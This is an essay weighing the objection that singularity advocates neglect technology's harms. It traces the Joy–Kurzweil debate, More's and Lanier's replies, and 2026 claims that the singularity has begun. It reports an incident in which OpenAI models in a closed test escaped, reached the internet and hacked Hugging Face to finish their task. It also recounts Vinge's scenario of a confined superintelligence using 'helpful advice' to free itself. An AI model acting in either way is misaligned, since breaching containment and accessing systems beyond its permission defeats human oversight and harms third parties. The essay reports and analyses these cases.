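# The objection that singularity advocates neglect the harms of technology

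## What is singularity thinking, and what is it accused of leaving out?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and in 2026 leaders of several AI companies said publicly that the period had begun. A singularity advocate is someone who expects a singularity and thinks it desirable, at least if people guide it well. Advocates look forward to faster science, great wealth and an end to most disease, and some hope that people will overcome their biological limits altogether. Particularly since 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay on the dangers of new technology, critics have objected that advocates dwell on these benefits and neglect the harms.

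The objection fits some accounts of the singularity better than others, because one of the founding accounts centres on catastrophe.

### The main versions

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He did not mention thinking machines there, or record whether von Neumann welcomed the prospect.

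The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and so on in a rapid chain that Good called an intelligence explosion. The argument also assumes that the gains do not shrink too fast. Suppose each gain in ability leads to a further gain *r* times as large. The gains add up without limit if *r* is 1 or more, but if *r* is one half, all the later gains together come to no more than the first one, and there is no explosion.

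The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge thought that existing models of the world would be useless past that point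 and that forecasting would stop.

Vinge thought the result could be dangerous. He quoted Good's argument, including the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and added that it might not be the scariest. He also doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives its adopters an economic or military advantage. But he thought people could still influence the starting conditions.

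The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most hopeful form and its most exact dates in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He based his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. One of his measures is the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. From such trends he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). He expected nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces to bring about the merger, which he regards as a continuation of what people have always done: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans" (Fortune, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026).

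In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Eden (2016) found three features in all the careful accounts of the singularity: acceleration, superintelligence (minds far beyond the human range) and discontinuity (a break past which earlier experience is no guide). The image behind the break is the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides everything inside it from observers outside. But Eden also found that writers use "singularity" for two quite different scenarios. In the first, machines overtake people, and writers usually describe this with dread. In the second, people enhance themselves until they become the superior minds, and the descriptions are usually utopian. He blamed the ambiguity for endless confusion in the debate.

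It also confuses the objection about harms. The objection seems apt when aimed at Kurzweil's merger, but odd when aimed at Vinge's paper or the later singularity thinkers who warn mainly of human extinction. Kurzweil's method is also in tension with Vinge's conclusion. If nobody can see past the singularity, nobody has grounds for promising that it will go well. Anyone who claims to see past it by extending trends to 2045 should also explain where the harmful trends lead.

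### From forecast to description

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all wrote about something still to come. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* that it had already begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, wrote much the same on X.

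*Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that the payments company also told its investors in August that 1 January 2026 had been the "beginning of the singularity". On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", according to the text of his lecture, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), which he published two days later. By November *Fortune* had put together a set of magazine articles around the word. The lead article, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), includes a more cautious remark by Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, who said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

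These people do not all mean the same thing by the singularity. Stripe's founders meant a turning point in long-term trends, and their evidence is commercial. The number of firms incorporating through one of Stripe's products more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the typical new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures are striking, but very good software tools could explain them without a superhuman mind. Kahn reports that Stripe itself supplied them to *Fortune*. In its letter to investors, the company treated the singularity as a reason to stay private, according to Primack and Lawler.

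Clark instead defines the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress until people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he cites AI contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers have designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. By that definition he has a good case, at least in mathematics. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers addressing more than 370 outstanding problems, and that mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs.

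Altman's version of the singularity leaves out the break that Eden found in every careful account. In his essay it "happens bit by bit", each wonder soon becomes routine, and people go on swimming in lakes and loving their families. A forecast this gradual is hard to refute, because ordinary-looking days count in its favour. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, applied a stricter test in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez. He wanted to see AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and he had seen neither.

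Whoever is right about the label, critics can reasonably ask different things of advocates who say the singularity has begun than of those who predict it. Nobody in 2005 could check a claim about life in 2045, but advocates who say the singularity has begun are talking about products people already use, which have a record of damage as well as benefit.

### The harms at issue

"The harms of technology" is a loose phrase, and the things it covers differ in their causes and their remedies.

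A side effect is an unintended harm from a technology that works as designed and is used as intended. Altman himself gives the example of social media feeds, whose algorithms are extremely good at keeping people scrolling. In his account, they do this by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what people want in the long run.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to do harm. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that as AI systems became better at writing code, they also became better at breaking into computers, and that "bad actors" are now racing to use them for hacking while others race to build defences. He described the good and bad effects as inseparable. If he is right, an advocate who counts better software as a benefit of AI must also count the hacking tools that come with it.

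In an accident, a system does damage that its makers did not intend. OpenAI had one in July 2026, days before Altman's podcast appeared, while testing two of its models in a closed environment. The models got out, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data, because they had identified it as a place that might have material they could use to complete the test. OpenAI said the lesson was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The models were pursuing a task that people had set them, as Jackson pointed out, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

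A distributional harm is a loss that falls on some people while others, or society on average, gain. Job loss is the obvious example. ABC News describes thousands of job cuts attributed to AI in industries as different as technology and airlines. These attributions are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, since an employer may have several reasons for a layoff. But AI can raise output by more than the wages lost and still leave the workers who lost them worse off.

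Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Vinge illustrated it with a mind shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than it does. He argued that over some years of its own time, the mind could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. If a superhuman machine escaped in this way and proved hostile or merely indifferent to people, they might not get a second chance, whereas the other kinds of harm leave survivors who can learn from them.

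People also disagree about whether certain outcomes are harms. Kurzweil considers merging with machines the great prize. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune discusses alongside him, warns that after enough changes to a brain "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves may end their own lives without knowing it. If she is right, the merger itself would cause the harm, and preventing misuse and accidents would not remove it.

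### Omission, underweighting and explaining away

The objection that singularity advocates neglect harm is separate from the claim that no singularity will happen, and a person can accept either one without the other. Vinge himself allowed that a singularity might never happen.

Critics who press the objection use "neglect" for at least three complaints. The simplest is that advocates leave the harms out. Anyone can check this by reading their work, and it isn't true of every writer on the singularity, since Vinge discussed both extinction and mass unemployment in 1993. How far he counts as an advocate is unclear. He confessed to "rampant technological optimism" and, in the same sentence, to sometimes wishing he could watch these events from a thousand years away. Whether an author omits the harms also depends on how much of their work the critic considers. Clark mentioned "potentially great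 peril" in his lecture before saying he would concentrate on the benefits, but he promised readers of his newsletter that he would take up the risks in later issues.

A subtler complaint is underweighting, in which advocates mention the harms but treat them as too unlikely or too small to affect the conclusion. One rough test is whether the author's recommendations would change if the passages on harm were removed. The complaint is difficult to settle because it presupposes some view of how much weight the harms deserve. For example, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when "the default" is for things not to be fine. Yet Altman's essay lists the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, as the first thing to solve, and it concedes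 that some things "will go really wrong". The two writers therefore disagree about how probable disaster is, which can't be settled by measuring how much of the essay discusses harm.

The remaining complaint is that advocates explain harms away by admitting them and then saying that more technology, or the wealth it creates, will put them right. Altman, for example, expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but says the world will grow rich so quickly that people will be able to "seriously entertain" policies that were out of reach before. The form of the argument is fine, since new wealth can pay for remedies that a poorer society could not afford. But advocates still need to show that the remedy will exist, that it will come in time, and that it will reach the people who bore the loss. Altman's wording goes no further than the first of these, because a government can entertain a policy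 for years without adopting it.

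## How did Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil disagree about the dangers?

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he expected people to come close to immortality by merging with machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he felt sure Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers, understating the probability of a bad outcome". The essay, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, was the first well-known statement of the objection.

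Joy thought Kurzweil gave the dangers too little weight, though Kurzweil did discuss them. The passage that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had chosen to print. It describes two possible futures. In one, people hand more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

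Joy was also struck by how calmly other technologists took such prospects. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to replace humans altogether and didn't count this as a loss. At a debate with Joy at Stanford, which Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) describes, Moravec argued that people should be proud to bring about this higher form of evolution even if it wiped them out.

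### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a replicator can multiply, so a small accident or a single malicious act can grow into a very large one. If the number of replicators doubled every hour, one would become almost 17 million within a day.

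In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy compared self-replication to the spread of flu, and granted that a replicator spreads only until it reaches some limit. The argument is strongest for viruses, which already spread this way. For nanotechnology, Joy relied on the "gray goo" scenario, in which tiny self-copying machines destroy all other life. He thought the breakthrough that would make them possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it did not come in that time. About 25 years after Joy's essay, the writer James Pethokoukis called such machines a science-fiction cliché in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*.

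Joy next claimed that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. An atomic bomb needs rare materials and large facilities, which in practice had meant a government. But he expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 by about 2030, and he told Salon that people who owned them would be able to manufacture whatever they could design, including new diseases. However, a faster computer only helps with designing a virus, and somebody still has to make it. Joy acknowledged to Walker that genetic engineers still needed laboratory experiments, though he expected that barrier to disappear. His forecast has held up better for design than for manufacturing. Researchers have since designed viruses with AI, as Clark noted in Bangkok, but they still used laboratories to make them.

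Joy also argued that complex systems produce surprises. The overuse of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria, and campaigns to kill malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced DDT-resistant mosquitoes. Joy had tried for twenty years to make computers as reliable as he wanted, without succeeding, and this persuaded him that people overestimate their ability to design things.

He was less clear about where the surprise would come from. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw. Yet he told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him, and that he wanted to keep the technology away from "crazy people". These fears call for different remedies, because keeping dangerous tools away from individuals would not stop a careless company from causing a disaster.

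The argument about surprises also applies to Joy's own remedy, since a ban changes a complex system too. Pethokoukis suggests that Joy's warning "possibly" helped to keep the US government's nanotechnology programme, which began in 2000, away from the molecular machines its supporters had hoped for, though the machines may just have been too hard to build. If they could have done even half of what enthusiasts promised, delaying them did real harm.

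Joy did not think defences would solve the problem. He told Walker that attackers have the advantage because a defence has to be perfect. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself. Perfection is too high a standard for most harms, because even a vaccine that fails one time in ten is well worth having. But it is a reasonable standard if a single failure could kill everyone, which was the case Joy had in mind.

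Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which means giving up research or development that people judge too dangerous. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the international convention that followed in 1972. He said the US government had realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy. He wanted a similar system of inspection for the new technologies. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical oath and have the courage to blow the whistle. He admitted that inspection would be harder this time because the same research leads to ordinary commercial products, and that it would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

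The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme that violated it. Germ weapons also had almost no commercial value, so giving them up cost little, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to be enormously lucrative.

Joy also never specified which kinds of knowledge people should give up. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good, so he can't have meant all of genetic engineering. When Salon pressed him on how this would work, he tentatively suggested secret patents, then immediately doubted whether anyone could enforce them.

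### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*, and he began by agreeing with Joy. He shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and had helped bring the dangers to his attention. When others said that Joy's scenarios were not feasible, Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy, because he thought they were assuming a constant pace of progress and overlooking that it was speeding up. He wrote that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

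Kurzweil did not claim that the odds were comfortable either. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which, taken literally, allows for an almost 50% chance of failure. Joy cited this alongside an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie, who had studied human extinction and put the risk at 30% or more. These figures alone don't show which of the two was more optimistic.

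Kurzweil was an optimist because of the weight he gave to technology's benefits. He pointed out that people two centuries earlier would have thought it mad to live with today's nuclear arsenals, yet hardly anyone in 2000 would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives of that time. He also asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the technology.

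The historical comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can be asked whether the risks were worth taking, and they would give the same answer whether the world had been safe all along or just lucky. The question about cancer patients is a powerful challenge to anyone who wants to ban bioengineering, but Joy did not want to ban it.

Kurzweil's main argument against broad relinquishment, which means giving up a whole field, was that people cannot remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science together. He took this argument from Kaczynski, who had concluded that people should get rid of the whole technological system.

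Kurzweil added that a broad ban would fail in practice. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, and that a company or country that held back would commit "economic suicide". The work would continue underground without ethics or regulation, and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

Part of this is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own theory. If his law of accelerating returns is right, researchers working in secret would lose much of what makes progress fast, because they can't publish openly, hire freely or sell to a mass market that would fund further work. A ban could therefore slow a field considerably without stopping it, and defenders could use the time. His stronger point is that responsible researchers would be the first to obey a ban, and they are the people most likely to build the defences. The Soviet weapons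 programme supports his claim that banned work can continue in secret, though the violator was a government rather than a terrorist group.

Kurzweil was also arguing partly against a position that Joy did not hold. He described Joy as wanting to halt whole fields such as nanotechnology, but Joy had written of "certain" kinds of knowledge and "certain" technologies. Later in his reply, Kurzweil said they agreed that technology "will and should progress", and that any disagreement was about "the granularity of relinquishment".

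Kurzweil supported fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers continue working in a field but give up particular capabilities. One of his examples was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture", a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a central server, which can withhold them. Kurzweil noted that this would not work for natural organisms, whose cells carry their own instructions.

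He was franker about the limits of these safeguards in a 2005 lecture, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006). He said that a determined person could defeat the broadcast architecture, that terrorists would not follow ethical guidelines, and that he did not think accidents were the main danger. If so, fine-grained relinquishment does the least to prevent deliberate misuse, which worried him most. It helps careful people avoid accidents but leaves malicious people free to carry on, which was one of his own objections to broad bans.

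Kurzweil therefore relied mostly on defence. He expected protective technologies to develop alongside the threats, and took some comfort from how people had coped with computer viruses. He proposed fighting a new biological virus by reading its genetic sequence within days and then mass-producing a drug that switches off its genes. He thought people would eventually need an immune system of self-copying machines to protect them from hostile nanotechnology.

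In his lecture, Kurzweil described a scenario at least as frightening as any of Joy's. Replicators spread quietly until they have used up one in a thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms, and then multiply everywhere at once. Kurzweil said they could then destroy the biosphere in about ninety minutes. That would take about fifty doublings, so each machine would have to copy itself in less than two minutes, and he offered no design that could do this. But even if the machines were much slower, a defence might come too late if people began to design it after the attack started. The defensive machines would have to be everywhere beforehand, and Kurzweil admitted that they would then look just like the first stage of an attack. He also accepted Joy's point that they might turn on the people they were meant to protect, but he argued that this was no reason to do without them, just as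 the risk of autoimmune disease is no reason to do without an immune system.

This defence fails when the threat is AI. Kurzweil held that a solution has to be more intelligent than the problem, so nanotechnology could deal with dangerous viruses and AI could deal with dangerous nanotechnology. But nothing more intelligent would be available to deal with an AI that is smarter than people and bent on destroying them. He hoped that AI would grow out of an open, democratic society and take on its values. He conceded that this was not foolproof but called it "the best we can do", a concession Joy could have quoted in support of his own position.

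### Max More's harsher reply

The philosopher Max More had answered Joy in May 2000, five months before Kurzweil. More was a leading transhumanist, meaning he wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

He thought it absurd to expect six billion people to give up technologies with great medical, economic and military value. He pointed out that the world had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only responsible countries stopped, they would leave themselves vulnerable to irresponsible ones. He wanted open societies to move faster and work harder on defences.

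More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. Suppose that relinquishment would reduce the probability of disaster by *d*, that a disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and that giving up the research would cause a loss of *C*. Relinquishment is then worthwhile if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Joy concentrated on *L*, which is enormous if everybody dies. More thought *C* was enormous too, because he counted everyone who would die of diseases that the research could have cured, and even deaths from old age, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity. But his most important claim was that *d* is about zero, and negative if only responsible people comply. If *d* is negative, a larger *L* strengthens the argument against relinquishment.

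More asserted this about *d* without really showing it. By 2000, 55 years after the first atomic bomb, fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons. This hardly shows that controls achieve nothing, although they did fail if the goal was to stop the spread completely.

He also went further than Kurzweil by arguing from values. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the chances of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and progress. Better evidence about the dangers could not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

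More accused Joy of the opposite neglect, calling his warnings "unbalanced fear-mongering" that gave too little emphasis to the benefits. This is a little unfair, since Joy wrote that each of the technologies offered "untold promise" and mentioned possible cures for most diseases. More had better grounds for complaining that Joy gave no credit to the Foresight Institute's years of work on the dangers of nanotechnology. Joy's own experience shows that an intelligent reader can come away with an impression of only the benefits even when an author discusses the harms at length. He read Drexler's first book on nanotechnology in the 1980s and came away feeling good about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

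Despite his scorn, More accepted voluntary, fine-grained limits where there are safer ways to reach the same goal, and he granted that transhumanists had to keep working on the danger of runaway AI.

### Jaron Lanier and the role of human choice

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the forecasts that he thought Joy and Kurzweil shared. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that Joy had accepted the forecasts of Kurzweil and others but reacted with terror where they felt awe.

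Lanier doubted the forecasts because computer hardware was improving exponentially but software was not. He wrote that his laptop ten years earlier had taken about an hour to index its files, while his new, far more powerful one needed all night. He concluded that intelligent machines would probably not arrive. Joy had also started from the unreliability of software, but he concluded that such machines would probably go wrong. Joy's conclusion has held up better, since the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone directing each step.

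Lanier's other objection, which does not depend on any forecast about software, was that whatever happens will be the responsibility of "individual people who do specific things". He argued that treating technology as autonomous is a self-fulfilling prophecy. He gave the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need because it improves their credit scores. The scoring program seems clever, he wrote, only because people have made themselves stupid for its benefit. He was attacking the claim that a technology will arrive whatever people decide. Anyone who accepts that claim can excuse the harms by saying nobody could have prevented them. Even the Hugging Face incident supports Lanier on this point, since people had set the models their task.

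In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) denied that he considered any particular future inevitable. He claimed only that evolution, in which he included technology, would continue at its exponential pace, and he agreed that "our destiny is in our hands". Yet a year earlier he had called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result" of the trend towards smaller devices. The two statements are consistent if people can decide how to use technology but not how fast it develops. But relinquishment is an attempt to change that pace, so Kurzweil can't assume the pace is fixed when he argues that relinquishment must fail.

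In his 2005 lecture, Kurzweil defended the idea of a fixed pace with an analogy from physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the behaviour of trillions is very regular. He argued that the overall trend of technology is likewise predictable, even though single projects are not. The analogy is a poor guide to what a deliberate policy could do, because people, unlike molecules, can respond to a forecast by agreeing to prevent what it predicts.

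Lanier's charge fits Joy less well. Joy told Salon that people had designed constitutions and social safety nets, and that they could choose their future in the same way. But he too sometimes wrote as if technology had a will of its own. For example, he wrote that the atomic bomb project took on "a life of its own", continuing after Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for it. But he also reported that some physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for carrying on. That sounds more like Lanier's view, in which particular people make the decisions.

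Lanier's own fear was about inequality. He thought the very rich might buy such long lives and such improved children that they would become almost a separate species. Kurzweil replied that these technologies fall in price so quickly that they soon become almost free. Falling prices would not help much, though, if the first people to get the technologies used their head start to entrench themselves.

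### How far the two men converged

Joy planned a book to follow his essay, and wrote two manuscripts. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (November 2003), he explained that he was holding the book back because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions. He still thought that investors were putting large sums into dangerous fields because they would not have to pay for the damage. But according to Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*, he now wanted to do whatever he could to "give the good guys a head start", an aim Kurzweil could also have expressed.

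Two years later the two men wrote a newspaper article together. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had published its full genome in an online database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They admitted making the virus from scratch would be difficult, but thought somebody could modify an ordinary flu virus with the eight published genes. They wanted scientists to publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why the virus was so deadly, and to share the full sequence only under security safeguards. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

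The article combines a limit on knowledge, which Joy had asked for, with Kurzweil's fine-grained approach and his emphasis on defence. It also shows that even a narrow restriction affects both protective and destructive uses. A single genome had both, since supporters of publication said that the data would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. The restriction also came too late. A government department and a leading scientific journal, not an underground laboratory, had already released the genome, and the journal had insisted on publication.

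Joy and Kurzweil were both still asking for work that hardly anyone had done. In 2010 Singularity Hub, a website sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, conceded that the negative side needed more study. Ten years earlier, Max More had scolded Joy for ignoring how much advocates had already thought about the dangers, but they had evidently done less of that thinking than More implied.

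## Do the writings of singularity advocates neglect harms?

Ray Kurzweil and Sam Altman have both written at length about why they expect the singularity to be good for people, so their writings are a fair test of the objection. Both mention the harms. The dispute is over how much weight they give the harms and whether their answers to them are good enough.

### Counting pages in Kurzweil's books

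A book's table of contents is a crude guide to its author's priorities. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has 488 pages of main text, and the chapter on promise and peril takes up 36 of them (pages 391 to 426), or about 7%. Judging by the subheadings, he spends about 11 of those pages on the dangers and 19 on what to do about them.

Other harms get much less room. The effect of the singularity on work takes up about four pages, under the subheadings "Intellectual Property" and "Decentralization", while the destiny of the cosmos takes up about 27. Kurzweil spends 58 pages answering 14 criticisms, most of which are reasons to doubt that the singularity can happen or that a machine can have a mind. Only one, about the divide between rich and poor, is plainly about harm, and he answers it in about a page. He covers catastrophes in the previous chapter, but people who might lose out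 from a singularity that goes well hardly appear in the contents list.

After reading the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different worry in *The Singularity Is Far*. He allowed that people might build superintelligent AI and achieve eternal life within a century, though he thought this less likely than commonly supposed. He added that the possibility does not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. Counting the pages about harms would not reveal this kind of neglect, because hope for a technology can distract people from existing problems that the technology did not cause.

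Nineteen years later, Kurzweil gave 84 of the 292 pages of *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) to a chapter called "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better" and 20 to one called "Peril". The share for peril is again about 7%, but a chapter on work, "The Future of Jobs: Good or Bad?", fills 40 pages, or 14% of the main text, compared with less than 1% in 2005. If that chapter and the six-page dialogue with a sceptic at the end also count as being about harm, the total rises from 7% to 23%.

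The result depends heavily on what counts as a page about harm. Part of Kurzweil's chapter on peril in the 2005 book is about benefits, and he discusses runaway AI and tiny weapons in earlier chapters.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows the right percentage. A medicine's leaflet usually says far more about side effects than about benefits, yet the medicine may be well worth taking. A reader who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could find 7% generous, while someone who accepts Leslie's estimate of a 30% risk of extinction could find it reckless. The counts rule out the simplest complaint, that Kurzweil omits the dangers. They suggest that in 2005 he gave little attention to ordinary losses such as unemployment, but they can't show that he gave the wrong weight to disaster.

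### The remedies Kurzweil offers

In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil largely kept the position he had taken against Joy, which was to reject broad relinquishment, accept fine-grained relinquishment and invest in defences. The dangers affected his recommendations, since he ended with a programme for defence, but they seem to have had less effect on his predictions. He used the subheading "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future" in his discussion of existential risks, which is odd because that discussion lists ways that everyone might die.

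In 2025 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a largely favourable review of the 2024 book in its magazine *Regulation*. The review describes the newer chapter in some detail. Kurzweil discusses nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the design of new biological systems), nanotechnology and AI. He thinks AI could make nuclear command systems less likely to launch weapons in response to a faulty sensor. Scientists can sequence a new virus in about a day, and he wants them to then use AI to design vaccines quickly. He again proposes an immune system of friendly nanobots to defend against hostile ones.

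In all these cases, Kurzweil's remedy for a dangerous technology is another technology. Critics have this pattern in mind when they accuse advocates of explaining harms away, but the pattern alone isn't a fault, since some technological remedies, such as vaccines, work very well.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for Kurzweil. The Cato reviewer notes that the number of active warheads fell 85%, from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440. Governments did this mainly by agreeing to dismantle weapons as the Cold War ended. The most impressive reduction among the dangers the chapter covers therefore came from diplomacy, and it was a form of relinquishment. The reviewer also complains that Kurzweil never considers whether an advanced AI might start a nuclear war.

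Kurzweil divides the risks of superintelligent AI into misuse and two kinds of misalignment. In outer misalignment, the instructions people give a system don't match what they want. In inner misalignment, the system learns methods of reaching its goal that lead to bad behaviour. The remedies that the Cato reviewer highlights are commitments rather than technologies. They include the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for responsible development, and a pledge not to build weapons that choose and attack targets without direct human control. Kurzweil points out that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel have not taken the pledge. This is a frank admission, because it means the pledge does little to restrain the countries whose weapons matter most.

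### What reviewers found missing

In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review for *The Spectator*, Honigmann (2024) complained that Kurzweil shrugs off the effect on jobs, although Kurzweil spends forty pages on the subject. According to the Cato reviewer, Kurzweil cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that workers in developed economies spend 63% of their time on tasks that existing technology could automate. Kurzweil thinks half of this automation could be complete by 2030 if firms adopt AI quickly, whereas McKinsey expected that around 2045. He accepts that many workers will lose their jobs and be unable to retrain quickly. He expects new kinds of work to appear and a richer society to afford a better safety net, but concedes that a safety net can't replace the sense of purpose people get from a job.

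Kurzweil therefore can't fairly be accused of ignoring unemployment. But Honigmann has a good point about timescales. Job losses look small over a century or two, but a typist who loses her job at fifty isn't compensated by the work her grandchildren will find.

Joshua Huminski made a related argument in the Diplomatic Courier when he pointed out that the rapid change Kurzweil expects undermines his optimism about how well people will adapt. Kurzweil takes comfort from the bank tellers who found other work after cash machines arrived. If AI changes everything much faster than any earlier technology did, past adjustments are poor evidence that people will cope this time. Huminski was wrong, however, to say that Kurzweil leaves all the downsides to the very end, because the chapter on jobs begins two-thirds of the way through.

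Kurzweil answers that during the transition "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". But he expects people to connect their brains to computers during the 2030s, and he thinks half of the automation could be complete by 2030. By his timetable, many people would lose their jobs before they could get the enhancement that is supposed to help them adapt. They would need other help in the meantime, such as the safety net, which depends on what governments decide.

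In *Robots in your veins*, a *New York Times* review, the novelist and essayist Nathaniel Rich (2024) objected to the way Kurzweil attaches conditions to his promises. He quoted Kurzweil's assurance that "we will transform life on earth profoundly for the better" if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. With that condition, the claim is hard to deny and tells the reader very little, because almost any technology would improve life if people solved every problem it raised. Rich also quoted the blunter statement that "society will adapt", and concluded that optimism taken to such an extreme "becomes fatalism". If adaptation is certain, nobody in particular has to bring it about.

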